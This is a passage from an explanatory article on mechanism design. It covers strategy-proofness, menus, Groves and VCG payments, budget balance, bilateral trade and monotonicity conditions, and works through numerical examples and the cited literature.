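| Second-price auction | Highest bid 35 | Object for 35, or nothing | Object for 35, profit 5 | Object for 35, profit 5 |
| First-price auction | Highest bid 35 | Object for 36, 37, 38 and so on, or nothing | Object for 40, profit 0 | Object for 36, profit 4 |
| Third-price auction | Bids of 45 and 30 | Object for 30, or nothing | Nothing, profit 0 | Object for 30, profit 10 |
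| Highest total welfare, no payments | Ana and Cal honest | Ben can have X, Y or Z for free | Z, worth 0 | X, worth 8 |

The second-price auction passes both parts, since a truthful bid always picks the better of the two options.

The first-price auction fails the first part of the condition because the price of the object depends on the winner's own bid. The third-price auction passes that part, since the winner pays the second-highest rival bid whatever she bids. But it fails the second part, as Schwartz and Wen (2008) observe in *A Revelation Principle for Dominant Strategy Implementation*. The bidder would want to buy at 30 but gets nothing.

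The unpaid rule for the three posts also fails the second part. Ben can get X by reporting more than 9 for it, or Y by reporting, say, 6 for Y and nothing for the other posts. He would pay nothing for any post, and his honest report ranks X highest, yet the rule gives him Z. To keep this assignment and make truth dominant, the organiser would have to charge enough for X and Y that Ben prefers Z whenever the rule gives it to him.

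### Large economies and taxes

Peter Hammond published an early version of the characterisation in 1979, for economies with so many people that no one person can affect the totals. He writes in *Abstracts of Articles and Research Papers* that the incentive compatible mechanisms in such an economy are those that let each person choose from a set that does not depend on her own characteristics. The standard case is a market in which nobody can influence prices.

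Córdoba and Hammond (1998), in *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange*, explain why the problem is simpler with many participants. One person's false report then leaves the overall distribution of reported preferences unchanged, so the organiser can base everyone's menu on that distribution. With few participants, the organiser has to work out each person's menu without using that person's report.

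Córdoba and Hammond do this for a finite number of traders by dividing them into two groups and using each group's reports to set the other's prices and budget limits. The two groups' trades may not match, so one further trader takes up the difference where possible. The guarantee is only approximate. For a broad class of economies, the probability that somebody could gain by lying tends to zero as the number of traders grows.

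Roger Guesnerie and Jean-Charles Rochet developed the idea in the 1980s as the *taxation principle*. Suppose a government wants to tax people according to their ability to earn, which it cannot observe. It could ask each person to report her ability and assign her an income to earn and a tax to pay. If truthful reporting is best for everyone, two people who face the same menu and earn the same income must pay the same tax, or the one paying more would copy the other's report. The government could therefore publish a tax schedule instead and let people choose how much to earn.

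The taxation principle thus reverses the revelation principle by turning reports back into choices. With few participants, however, the organiser cannot show every participant her menu at the start, because each menu depends on what the others report.

A fixed menu prevents anyone from gaining by a false report alone, but people who can trade afterwards may still gain together. Suppose a seller charges 10 for one unit of a good and 15 for two. Two people who each want one unit would pay 20 in total, but only 15 if one of them claims to want two and passes the second on. *Multilaterally Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Random Aumann–Hildenbrand Macroeconomies* (Hammond, 1998) shows that, in very large economies, a rule withstands such schemes if everybody faces the same constant price per unit for every good that people can exchange among themselves. Under further assumptions about preferences,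 essentially no other rule does.

### Burkov and Enaleev's theorem

For the subordinate units that Burkov and Enaleev studied, the value of a plan, φᵢ, is the most a unit can gain under it by acting in its own interest. Their *perfect coordination condition* requires sets of plans Xᵢ(r₋ᵢ), which do not depend on the unit's own report, such that the plan it receives

maximises φᵢ(x, rᵢ) over all plans x in Xᵢ(r₋ᵢ).

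Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for every unit if and only if such sets exist. To prove that they exist whenever truthful reporting is dominant, the school's textbooks let Xᵢ be everything the unit can reach by changing its report, which is the menu defined above. Novikov therefore treats this part of the theorem as the taxation principle for a finite number of participants.

When several plans are equally good for a unit, the centre may choose the one it prefers. The theorem's second part states that, for a given incentive scheme, some mechanism of this form is optimal for a centre that judges mechanisms by their guaranteed result. The school's later books make this claim only for the narrower cases described earlier.

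Many planning mechanisms in this tradition set one internal price from everybody's reports, so a unit's own report can slightly change the price it pays. Burkov's school often assumed that units ignore this influence. Novikov compares the assumption with a result by Roberts and Postlewaite on large markets, where a trader's gain from influencing the price tends to zero as the market grows. But in a finite market, honest reporting is generally not a trader's best response. In a 2021 survey, Burkov, Enaleev and a co-author themselves called models that rely on the assumption "rather degenerate".

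### A price for every unit

Schwartz and Wen give a version for goods traded in quantities. In their *perfect price discriminating mechanism*, the others' reports set a separate price for each unit a participant might buy, and possibly a fixed fee. The organiser then gives her the quantity that is best for her according to her report. Suppose the first unit costs 10 and the second 15. A buyer who values a first unit at 18 and a second at 12 gets one unit and gains 8. If she reported a value of 16 for the second, she would get it too and lose 3 on it.

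Schwartz and Wen prove that every such mechanism is strategy-proof and that every strategy-proof direct mechanism has this form. The second claim requires private values, quasi-linear utility, and types that consist of a single number, with higher types valuing each additional unit at least as much as lower ones. The price of a unit is its value to the lowest type that would receive it, given the others' reports. In a second-price auction, the lowest winning type values the object at the highest rival bid, which is what the winner pays.

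They use the result to find the best strategy-proof rule for trade between one buyer and one seller. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost both lie between 0 and 1, there are no fixed fees, and nobody adds money from outside. Each trader's menu offers trade at a price set by the other's report or no trade, and both menus must lead to trade in the same cases.

A higher reported cost can stop a trade but never start one, so it cannot lower the buyer's price. The buyer's price is therefore lowest when the reported cost is 0. By the same reasoning, the seller's payment is highest when the buyer's reported value is 1. With those two reports, the buyer and seller trade (unless the rule almost never allows trade), and the buyer's price has to cover the seller's payment. So the buyer's lowest price is at least as high as the seller's highest payment. A fixed price between the two would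 allow every trade that the original rule allowed.

The best strategy-proof rule is therefore a fixed price that each trader can accept or refuse. If all values and costs are equally likely, the best price is 1/2, and the average gain from trade is 1/8. The best Bayesian mechanism, which trades whenever the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4, produces an average gain of 9/64, so requiring dominant strategies reduces the gain by a ninth.

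The same method gives the rule under which Jack and Jill paint their room only if each values it at half the cost or more. Schwartz and Wen apply such a rule to two islanders who may build a shared bridge, again with all values equally likely. They calculate that the rule produces, on average, 75 per cent of the net benefit the islanders would get by building the bridge whenever it is worthwhile.

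### What the menu leaves open

The characterisation identifies truthful rules but does not distinguish good ones from bad ones. A rule that always gives Ana post X offers her a menu of one item and is strategy-proof. So is a dictatorship, in which one person's menu contains every possible outcome and everyone else's contains only the outcome the dictator has chosen.

Menus help in comparing strategy-proof rules. Basteck and Lojkine show that one such rule is at least as good as another for a participant, whatever everyone's preferences, exactly when her menu under the first rule always includes everything on her menu under the second. Having more options cannot hurt her. If the first menu lacks an item from the second, she is worse off under the first rule whenever that item is her favourite. The proof assumes that any item could be her favourite. By this standard, even a dictatorship cannot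 be improved for everyone, because giving anybody else a choice takes something off the dictator's menu.

An organiser with a particular goal must find menus from which everyone can get their favourite item at the same time. Even with only two possible outcomes for the buyer and seller, this requirement ruled out everything better than a fixed price. Researchers also use menus to work out which rules meet several goals at once. Mackenzie and Trudeau (2026), in *Endogenous shareholding auctions*, do this for auctions where the organiser decides how much to produce after seeing the bids. They identify all the strategy-proof rules that are efficient and leave no bidder preferring another's result to her own.

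Working out a menu can also take a lot of computation. In an auction of 30 different objects, a bidder might win any of more than a billion combinations, each with its own price. Nisan notes that finding the assignment with the highest total welfare is intractable in many applications. Organisers may then use faster approximate methods, which might not give each participant the best item on her menu.

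To find a participant's menu under a strategy-proof rule without payments, the organiser can run the rule once for each item, using a report from the participant that ranks that item first, and check whether the participant gets it. According to Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2026), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, it was not clear before their work how else to construct the menus in deferred acceptance, a widely used procedure for matching applicants to institutions.

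## Maximising total welfare with payments

The organisation with three posts to fill wanted the assignment with the highest total welfare, but Ben could prevent this by exaggerating. The organisation can keep its assignment rule and still get honest reports if it charges for the posts. A participant who cared about the whole group's welfare would report honestly, because that would help the organisation choose the assignment with the highest true total. The right charges can give a self-interested participant the same aim.

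### The Groves payment

Suppose the organiser pays each participant the value that everyone else reports for the chosen outcome. Participant i then has a utility of

vᵢ(f(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ)) + Σⱼ rⱼ(f(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all participants j other than i. The organiser can also charge her an amount hᵢ(r₋ᵢ), which may depend on the others' reports but not on her own. Her net payment is then

pᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ) = hᵢ(r₋ᵢ) − Σⱼ rⱼ(f(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ)).

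Economists call this a *Groves payment*. It makes truth a dominant strategy for any rule f that maximises reported total welfare.

1. Whatever she reports, her utility is her true value for the outcome, plus the others' reported values for it, minus hᵢ(r₋ᵢ).
2. Her report cannot change hᵢ(r₋ᵢ), so she wants the outcome for which the other two terms add up to the most.
3. The rule picks the outcome with the highest total of reported values. If she reports truthfully, that total is exactly the sum she wants to maximise, so no other report can bring her a better outcome.

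The argument does not require the others to be honest, because their values enter her utility as they reported them.

With hᵢ set to zero, the organisation would pay Ana 5, Ben 14 and Cal 9, and each would have a utility of 14. If Ben reported 20 for X, he would get X, which is worth 8 to him, but his payment would drop to 5 because Ana would now have Z. His utility would fall from 14 to 13.

*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) considers a conglomerate whose head coordinates semi-autonomous subunits and needs accurate information from their managers. According to *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (Holmström, 1979), Groves and Loeb then showed that the same payments make truthful reporting a dominant strategy when participants can fully communicate their preferences.

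### Clarke's charge

Few organisations would pay out 28 to fill posts worth 14. Clarke (1971) had already described a pricing system for public goods with a fixed charge that a participant cannot influence by what she reports. In its usual form, hᵢ is the highest total the others could have reached without her. Her payment is then

(the others' best total without her) − (the others' total in the chosen outcome),

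which is the loss her presence causes them. The assignment rule together with these payments is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves or *VCG mechanism*.

| | Others' best total without her or him | Others' total in the chosen assignment | Payment | Value of post | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 13 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Ben | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cal | 12 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Without Ana, Ben would take X and Cal would keep Y, for a total of 13. With her, Ben and Cal have a total of 5, so she pays the difference of 8. Without Cal, the best assignment would give X to Ben and Y to Ana, for a total of 12. Ben takes the post nobody else wants and pays nothing.

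If Ben now reports 20 for X, he still wins it. Ana and Cal could have had a total value of 14 without him but get only 5 with him, so he pays the difference of 9. He values the post at 8, so his net gain is −1.

Each person's utility in the table is the amount by which her presence raises total welfare. Ana raises it from 13 to 14, so her utility is 1. *Fair Combinatorial Auctions* (2026) states more generally that every buyer's gain in an auction equals her marginal contribution. So if nobody can place a negative value on an outcome, a truthful participant never loses by taking part.

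With a single object for sale, the VCG mechanism is the second-price auction, since the winner deprives the second-highest bidder of the object and pays that bidder's bid. Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* describes the version for identical units, in which a bidder who wins two units pays the sum of her rivals' two highest losing bids. If those bids are 12 and 11, she pays 23.

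The mechanism also works for decisions that affect everyone. Suppose three neighbours value a street lamp at 10, −4 and −3. The lamp goes up because the total, 3, is positive. The first neighbour pays 7, because the other two would have refused the lamp and together been 7 better off. The other two pay nothing, because the lamp would still go up if either of them were left out. They also receive none of the 7, so they end up worse off than without a lamp.

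### Menu prices and market prices

The VCG payments give each person a price for each post. Ben and Cal could get a total of 13 if Ana were absent, but only 8 from X and Z if she takes Y, so her price for Y is 5.

| | Price of X | Price of Y | Price of Z | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 5 | 0 | X, for a gain of 1 |
| Ben | 9 | 5 | 0 | Z, for a gain of 0 |
| Cal | 8 | 3 | 0 | Y, for a gain of 2 |

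Each person's row does not depend on her own report, and the rule gives her the best choice in that row, as the menu condition requires. X costs Ben more than it costs Ana because he would be taking it from her, and she values it more than he does.

The amounts people pay for their posts would also work as ordinary prices. If the organisation charged everyone 8 for X, 3 for Y and 0 for Z and let them choose, Ana would be willing to take X, Cal would take Y and Ben would be willing to take Z, so each post would have one taker. Economists call such prices *market-clearing*.

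No lower prices would clear this market. If X cost less than 8, Ben would want it too. Ana gains 1 from X at a price of 8, so if Y cost less than 3, she would switch to it and compete with Cal. Raising the price of X would make Y more attractive to her, so Y must cost at least 3. The highest market-clearing prices, with Z free, are 9 for X and 5 for Y.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik showed in 1971 that such markets always have one set of market-clearing prices that is lowest for every item at once. Leonard (1983) showed in *Elicitation of Honest Preferences for the Assignment of Individuals to Positions* that these prices are the VCG payments, which connects them to truthful reporting. *An Incentive Compatible, Efficient Market for Air Traffic Flow Management* (2013) applies the result to flight slots and gives a complete proof, describing Leonard's as informal.

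Other market-clearing prices do not make truthful reporting a dominant strategy. *Note on VCG vs. Price Raising for Matching Markets* (2016) stresses that the equivalence depends on choosing the prices that are best for the buyers. If the organisation charged the highest market-clearing prices, Ana would pay 9 for X and gain nothing. If she reported a value of 8.5 instead, she would still get X and pay at most 8.5.

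### Whether other payments would work

An organiser who dislikes these payments might look for different ones that keep truthful reporting the best strategy under the same assignment rule. Whether any exist depends on which valuations participants might have.

Suppose a museum is publicly known to value an object at 4, and the rule gives the object to Ana if she reports a higher value. Under any Groves payment, getting the object costs her exactly 4 more than not getting it. If her value can only be 0 or 10, a price of 7 also makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy, because she wants the object at that price only if she values it at 10. If her value can be any number from 0 to 10, only a price of 4 works. At a price of 7, she would underreport a value of 5 to avoid buying the object, and at a price of 2, she would exaggerate a value of 3 to get it.

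Green and Laffont proved in 1977 that only Groves payments make truthful reporting a dominant strategy under a rule that maximises total welfare, provided that participants may have any valuation, or any continuous one. Holmström extended the result to much smaller sets of valuations, provided they are *smoothly connected*. In such a set, any valuation can change gradually into any other without leaving the set, and the values of the decisions the rule might choose along the way change at a limited rate. Every convex set, meaning one that contains all weighted averages of its members, is smoothly connected.

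Yoon (2020), in *The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains*, credits Carbajal (2010) with a necessary and sufficient condition. Gaps in the set of possible valuations allow a wider choice of payments, as with Ana's values of 0 and 10. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) finds the payments that earn the most for a seller in such cases.

If each person may have any non-negative values for the three posts, the set is convex and the organisation must use Groves payments. It can choose only the term hᵢ. Ausubel and Milgrom show that it loses this choice too, and must use the VCG mechanism, if losing bidders must neither pay nor receive anything and a bidder may value everything at zero. Holmström called his theorem "a negative one" because it means the organiser cannot avoid the drawbacks of Groves payments by finding another formula.

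### When truth stops being the best report

The proof assumes that values are private, that utility is quasi-linear and that the rule finds the true maximum. It also assumes that the organiser will collect the announced payments and that participants act alone. If any of these assumptions fails, truthful reporting may no longer be the best strategy.

Without private values, the VCG mechanism can reward lying. Suppose Ben has examined a painting and Ana has not. A genuine one is worth 40 to her and 30 to him, while a forgery is worth nothing to her and 5 to him. The organiser asks Ben what he found, works out both values from his answer and applies the VCG mechanism. If he says the painting is genuine, Ana gets it and pays 30. If he says it is a forgery, he gets it for nothing, because Ana's value is recorded as 0. When the painting is genuine, he therefore gains 30 by lying, because his report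 changes the value the organiser uses for Ana, and so his own price. Ausubel and Milgrom note that when each bidder's information is a single number, a generalised auction can still make truthful reporting an ex post equilibrium, though not a dominant strategy.

The assumption of quasi-linear utility fails when bidders have limited budgets. In Ausubel and Milgrom's example, bidder A values each of two radio licences at 1 billion dollars but cannot bid more than 1.2 billion in total. Bidder B values one licence at 0.8 billion. Bidder C values one at either 1.1 billion or nothing, and A does not know which. If C bids nothing, A can win both licences only if it bids less than 0.4 billion for a single one. If C bids 1.1 billion, A can win one licence only if it bids more than 0.8 billion for it. No bid by A is best in both cases, even though A would pay 0.8 billion in each, which is within its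 budget.

People can also gain by lying when the rule only approximately maximises total welfare. Suppose Cal has left, and the organisation fills the posts by a quick method. It finds the highest value that anyone still without a post has reported for a free post, gives that person the post, and repeats. Ana reports 9 for X and gets it, which leaves Ben with Y, worth 2 to him. The total is 11, although giving X to Ben and Y to Ana would produce 12. By Clarke's formula, Ana pays 8 − 2 = 6 and keeps 3. If she reports only 7 for X, Ben gets X and she gets Y, which is worth 4 to her, and she pays nothing. Her utility still rises and falls with total welfare, so when the method misses the best assignment, she can gain by lying to correct it. But whether a particular lie helps depends on what Ben reports, so she again has to guess his report.

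People must also believe that the organisation will charge what the rule specifies. If Ben expects it to waive the charge of 9 once he has X, the post is free to him again and he will report 20. If Ana expects it to inflate Ben's report and overcharge her, she has reason to report less than 9, as a bidder would if she expected the seller to add a false bid.

In the running example, Ben can collude with Ana and Cal at no loss to himself, because his honest report raises their payments and gains him nothing. If he reports zero for every post, the assignment stays the same, but Ana's payment drops from 8 to 1 and Cal's from 3 to 0. Together they save 10, and they can pay Ben part of that for his help.

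### Rules that are too hard to compute

Exact maximisation is very hard when there are many items. *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (2026) summarises what is known about auctions in which bidders value combinations of items. For most standard classes of valuations, finding the best allocation requires communication that grows exponentially with the number of items. The exception is *gross substitutes*, where raising the price of one item never reduces a bidder's demand for another. Faster algorithms can get fairly close to the best total for many other classes, but combining them with VCG payments can bring back the problem Ana exploited.

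One remedy is to choose a smaller set of outcomes in advance and find the best of those exactly. The Groves proof still works, since it doesn't require the rule to consider every possible outcome. *Inference Auctions* (2026) takes this approach for a platform that schedules users' requests. Its rule considers only schedules that follow a depth-first search, picks the one with the highest reported welfare and charges VCG payments. Truthful reporting is then an optimal strategy, but a schedule outside the set may have higher welfare.

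One alternative to maximising total welfare is to post prices. *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (2026) studies mechanisms in which each buyer faces prices that do not depend on her own report. The designer then has to find prices that bring total welfare close to the maximum.

### Where the money goes

Ana, Ben and Cal get posts worth 14 in total and pay 11 in total for them, so they keep 3 if the money leaves the group. Drawing lots would give them 11⅓ on average, with no payments. Total welfare before payments is therefore a poor guide to what the group keeps. A seller would keep the payments as income, but when colleagues share out posts or airlines share out landing slots, there may be nobody who ought to profit.

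The organisation cannot return the money in equal shares without giving Ben a reason to misreport. His share would be a third of 11, and he could increase it by reporting 8.9 for X instead of 8. He would still get Z, but Ana and Cal would pay 12.8 between them, so his share would rise by 0.6.

Truthful reporting remains a dominant strategy if each participant's rebate does not depend on her own report. Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2012), in *Undominated Groves Mechanisms*, describe a method due to Bailey and Cavallo that meets this condition. For each of the n participants, the organiser works out the lowest total revenue that any report of hers could have produced, given the others' reports, and pays her 1/n of it. Each rebate is at most 1/n of the actual revenue, so the organiser never pays back more than it collects.

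For the three posts, these lowest revenues are 1 for Ana, 1 for Ben and 5 for Cal. Each person gets back a third of their amount, or 2⅓ in total, so the group keeps 5⅓ instead of 3.

The method does much better in a single-object auction, where each bidder receives 1/n of the second-highest bid among the others. With values of 40, 35 and 10, the winner pays 35. The two highest bidders each get back a third of 10 and the lowest gets a third of 35, for a total of 18⅓. With ten bidders, the bidders get back at least four fifths of the revenue.

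In some problems rebates cannot help. Guo and colleagues cite Moulin's 1986 result that, when a group chooses among a finite number of costless public alternatives, any Groves payments other than VCG's that never run a deficit leave the group worse off than VCG in some cases. Apt, Conitzer and colleagues prove the same in *Welfare Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2008) for public projects whose costs are shared equally, but find that VCG can be improved when the shares differ. They also point out that an organiser who accepts a less efficient outcome can sometimes cut payments enough that participants gain overall.

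Green and Laffont showed that no rule can in general combine dominant strategies, maximum total welfare and payments that sum to zero. The *expected externality mechanism*, which Arrow and, separately, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet devised in the 1970s, balances the budget by requiring only Bayesian truthfulness. It pays each participant an amount equal to the average effect of her report on the others, who split the payment equally. The organiser must know the distribution of types to calculate these averages.

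*From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (Csóka, 2026) shows that this mechanism is open to collusion, using an example in which three people must decide on a project. Each gains 10 or loses 6 from it, with equal probability. Suppose the first would lose 6 and the second would gain 10, but they agree that both will report a gain of 10. If the third reports a loss, the project goes ahead when it should not, which raises the first two people's combined utility from 1 to 6.

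Csóka and co-authors propose a different balanced mechanism that takes the reports in order. If a report raises what another person can expect to get from the decision, that person pays the reporter the increase. If it lowers that amount, the reporter pays them the decrease. In the example, an honest participant gets 3 on average, whatever the others do. The highest possible average total is 9, and each honest participant outside a coalition still gets 3, so the coalition cannot gain on average if everyone outside it is honest. The guarantee covers only averages taken before people learn their types. Once they know their types, reporting truthfully may not be the best response to every set of reports from the others.

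*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (2026) keeps the VCG assignment and balances the budget by leaving participants unsure which of several payment rules will apply. This works if participants judge each report they could make by whichever rule would leave them worst off. The paper finds that the method can cause problems with liquidity and participation. It would also not suit an organiser who wants to publish the exact payments.

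### Trade between a buyer and a seller

With trade, the budget problem is reversed. Suppose a seller values an object at 4 and a buyer values it at 10. Under the VCG mechanism, the buyer pays 4, the value the seller gives up. The seller receives 10, the value the buyer gets from her participation. Each of them gains 6, but the trade produces only 6 in all, so the organiser has to add the other 6.

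A fixed charge cannot recover the money if both traders are free to refuse. A seller whose cost is above the buyer's value does not trade and gains nothing, so she would refuse to take part if charged. Because the charge cannot depend on her own report, a seller with a cost of 4 cannot be charged either. The same applies to the buyer. According to Ausubel and Milgrom, this was the main point of Vickrey's 1961 article, in which he found that a marketing agency could not run such a market without a subsidy.

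Weakening the requirement from dominant-strategy to Bayesian truthfulness does not solve the problem. Novikov states the *Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem* of 1983 for one buyer and one seller with independent private values, each drawn from a distribution with positive density on an interval, where the interiors of the two intervals overlap. Under these conditions, no mechanism can be Bayesian incentive compatible, leave both traders willing to take part, balance the budget and carry out every worthwhile trade.

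The theorem does not rule out getting most of the gains from trade. In the earlier example, where all values and costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, carrying out every worthwhile trade would produce an average gain of 1/6. The best Bayesian mechanism achieves 84 per cent of that, and the best fixed price achieves 75 per cent. The VCG mechanism would achieve the full 1/6, but it would need an average subsidy of 1/6.

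### Selling packages

A seller who keeps the VCG payments may earn nothing. In another example from Ausubel and Milgrom, a government sells two radio licences. Bidder 1 wants only the pair and would pay 2 billion dollars for it. Bidders 2 and 3 each want one licence and would each pay 2 billion. The VCG mechanism gives bidders 2 and 3 a licence each. The other bidders get a total value of 2 billion whether or not bidder 2 takes part, so bidder 2 pays nothing, and the same is true of bidder 3. If bidder 3 had stayed away, the government would have earned 2 billion.

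Bidder 1 and the government would both have been better off if they had agreed on a price of 1 billion for the pair. Economists say that an outcome is in the *core* when no group of participants can do better by dealing among themselves in this way.

Bidders who should lose can exploit the same weakness. Suppose bidders 2 and 3 value a licence at only 0.5 billion each, so both licences should go to bidder 1. If bidders 2 and 3 each bid 2 billion anyway, they win and pay nothing. Neither would gain by exaggerating alone, because that bidder would pay 1.5 billion for a licence it values at 0.5 billion. But one bidder who wants both licences could enter under two names and place both bids.

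These problems disappear if bidder 1 instead values each licence separately at 1 billion. Bidders 2 and 3, with their original values, would then pay 1 billion each. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that the VCG outcome is always in the core if the goods are substitutes for every bidder. But if even one bidder's preferences violate this condition, the other bidders can have values that produce all the problems above. Ausubel and Milgrom consider the lack of revenue enough to reject the mechanism for most practical purposes, and describe real applications as "rare at best".

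*Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* proposes an alternative to the Vickrey auction, a family of auctions in which a proxy raises each bidder's offers on her behalf. The outcome is in the core for the reported preferences, and when goods are not substitutes, the seller can earn more in equilibrium than under Vickrey's rule. But bidders no longer have a dominant strategy. Under the conditions of the uniqueness theorem, if losing bidders neither pay nor receive anything, any payments other than Vickrey's must either give some bidder a reason to lie or make the outcome less efficient.

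### What the organiser would have to know

These conflicts arise because one mechanism has to work for every combination of values. Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, asks how much an organiser would have to know beforehand to avoid them when a group can keep the status quo or choose some alternative. The organiser would need to know the highest total gain that any alternative offers, but not who gains or which alternative is best.

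The organiser chooses a number r. The buyer and seller trade if the buyer's reported value exceeds the seller's reported cost by at least r/2. The buyer then pays the seller's reported cost plus r/2, and the seller receives the buyer's reported value minus r/2. Neither trader's report affects her own price, so reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy for any r. The table shows the results for a cost of 4 and a value of 10, where the gain from trade is 6.

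| r | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Each trader gains | Organiser's balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 | −2 |
| 6 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 16 | no trade | no trade | 0 | 0 |

Any r from 6 to 12 gives an efficient trade without a deficit. An organiser who knows that a worthwhile trade would produce a gain between 4 and 8 can safely choose 8. To balance the budget exactly, r must equal the gain. Nakamura proves that neither requirement can be loosened, because a mechanism that had to work for any wider range of gains would fail for some of them.

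With n people, the range for avoiding a deficit runs from (n − 1)/n of r up to r. The organiser must know the gain to within half of r when there are two people, but to within a tenth of r when there are ten, so the method works best for disputes among few people. Nakamura's example is a boundary dispute between two farmers, where a mediator might estimate the possible gain from land records and crop yields. The estimate must come from outside evidence like this, because the farmers could influence what they pay if it were based on their own reports.

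Even if the mediator gets the estimate wrong, neither farmer gains by lying, and neither ends up worse off than under the status quo. If r is too low, the mediator has to cover a deficit, and if it is much too high, the farmers miss a worthwhile settlement. A cautious mediator will therefore tend to choose a high r, even though every increase leaves the farmers with less of the gain.

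## Which other assignment rules payments can make truthful

Groves payments make truthful reporting a dominant strategy under a rule that maximises total welfare, but an organiser may have a different goal. Nisan mentions raising more revenue, treating people more fairly and finishing a set of computing jobs as early as possible. An organiser may also have to settle for a rule that only approximates the highest total welfare. Payments can make truthful reporting dominant for only some of these goals, and an organiser can often tell which from the assignment rule alone.

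### One object and the threshold payment

With one object for sale, payments can make a rule truthful exactly when each bidder's chance of winning never falls as her reported value rises, whatever the others report. Economists call such a rule *monotone*. Myerson (1981) proved the Bayesian version in *Optimal Auction Design*, which concerns a bidder's chance of winning averaged over the others' possible values. The same argument works for dominant strategies.

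Goldner (2023), in *DS 574 Algorithmic Mechanism Design Lecture #2*, shows that no payments can make it truthful to award the object to the second-highest bidder. Suppose a bidder's rivals report 5 and 10. She wins if she reports 7, which puts her second, but loses if she reports 12, which puts her first. Let p be how much more she pays if she wins than if she loses. If her value is 7, she will report it only if winning is at least as good as losing, so p can be at most 7. If her value is 12, she will report it only if losing is at least as good as winning, so p must be at least 12, and no payment meets both conditions.

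Under a monotone rule without lotteries, a bidder whose report decides whether she wins has a threshold, above which she wins and below which she loses. The organiser charges her the threshold if she wins and nothing if she loses. Her options are then the object at that price or nothing, and an honest report gets her the better of the two. In a second-price auction, the threshold is the highest rival bid.

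Threshold payments also make truthful bidding the best strategy under some rules that don't always give the object to the bidder who values it most. Myerson looked for the auction that earns a seller the most on average. Suppose Dora's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10 and Emil's anywhere between 0 and 20, and the object is worth nothing to the seller. Under Myerson's rule, Emil gets the object only if his value is at least 10 and exceeds Dora's by at least 5. Otherwise Dora gets it, provided her value is at least 5. If Dora's value is 8 and Emil's is 12, Dora wins and pays 7, the lowest value at which she would still have won. Some welfare is lost because Emil values the object more, but the rule earns the seller more when Emil's value is high. If Emil's value is 16 and Dora's is still 8, he pays 13, whereas he would pay only 8 in a second-price auction.

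A similar formula covers rules that give a bidder varying amounts of something, such as clicks on an advertisement. Let x(b) be the amount she gets if she reports a value of b per unit, with the other reports fixed. If a report of zero costs nothing, her payment must be

p(b) = b·x(b) − ∫₀ᵇ x(z) dz.

Suppose an advertiser gets 100 clicks if she reports a value of at least 2 per click and 300 if she reports at least 5. If she reports 6, she pays 1,800 − 600 = 1,200. That is 2 for each of the first 100 clicks and 5 for each of the other 200, so the price of each click is the lowest report that would have won it.

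Monotonicity concerns only the assignment, so an outsider can look for violations by trying different bids. In *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, Milionis and Pires (2026) asked how many combinations of bids she would have to try if she could not see how the rule works. To be sure of catching a single violation, she may need to try a number of combinations that grows exponentially with the number of bidders, n. She needs only roughly n/ε trials, ignoring logarithmic factors, to detect a rule that differs from every monotone rule in at least a share ε of all combinations.

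### Weak monotonicity

When there are more than two outcomes, a person's report is a list of values, and there is no single number to raise. But incentives still restrict how the outcome can change with her report. Suppose that, with the others' reports fixed, the rule chooses outcome a when her valuation is v and outcome b when it is v′. If p(a) and p(b) are the prices she faces, truthful reporting requires

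v(a) − p(a) ≥ v(b) − p(b) and v′(b) − p(b) ≥ v′(a) − p(a).

Adding the two inequalities removes the prices and leaves

v′(b) − v′(a) ≥ v(b) − v(a).

So if her new report changes the outcome from a to b, the value she reports for b relative to a must not have fallen. Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006) call this condition *weak monotonicity* in *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation*. With one object and no lotteries, it means that a winner who reports a higher value still wins.

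The *Supplement* to the same paper uses the condition to rule out the well-known fairness principle of making the worst-off person as well off as possible. Suppose Dora and Emil each get one of two objects, a and b, and Emil values a at 1 and b at 2.

| Dora's values for a and b | Lower of the two people's values if Dora gets a | Lower value if Dora gets b | Dora gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 10 | 2 | 1 | a |
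| 0.5 and 2 | 0.5 | 1 | b |

Dora gets a when b is worth 6 more to her, so b must cost her at least 6 more than a. She gets b when it is worth only 1.5 more, so b can cost at most 1.5 more than a. No price meets both conditions. The rule helps people who report low values, and payments cannot remove the incentive to do so.

### Cyclic monotonicity

Weak monotonicity is necessary but not always sufficient. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example with three outcomes and a person who can have only three types.

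| | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | The rule chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 55 | 70 | a |
| Type 2 | 0 | 60 | 85 | b |
| Type 3 | 0 | 40 | 75 | c |

Suitable prices exist for any two of these types, but not for all three. To stop types 1 and 2 from reporting each other's type, b must cost 55 to 60 more than a. For types 2 and 3, c must cost 25 to 35 more than b, and for types 1 and 3, c must cost 70 to 75 more than a. The first two requirements together make c cost at least 80 more than a. Type 3 would then report type 1, because c is worth only 75 more to her than a.

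Rochet's condition of 1987, *cyclic monotonicity*, covers such chains. Take any list of types v₁, …, vₖ, let aⱼ be the outcome the rule chooses for type vⱼ, and treat the first type as following the last. Then the condition is

Σⱼ [vⱼ(aⱼ) − vⱼ(aⱼ₊₁)] ≥ 0.

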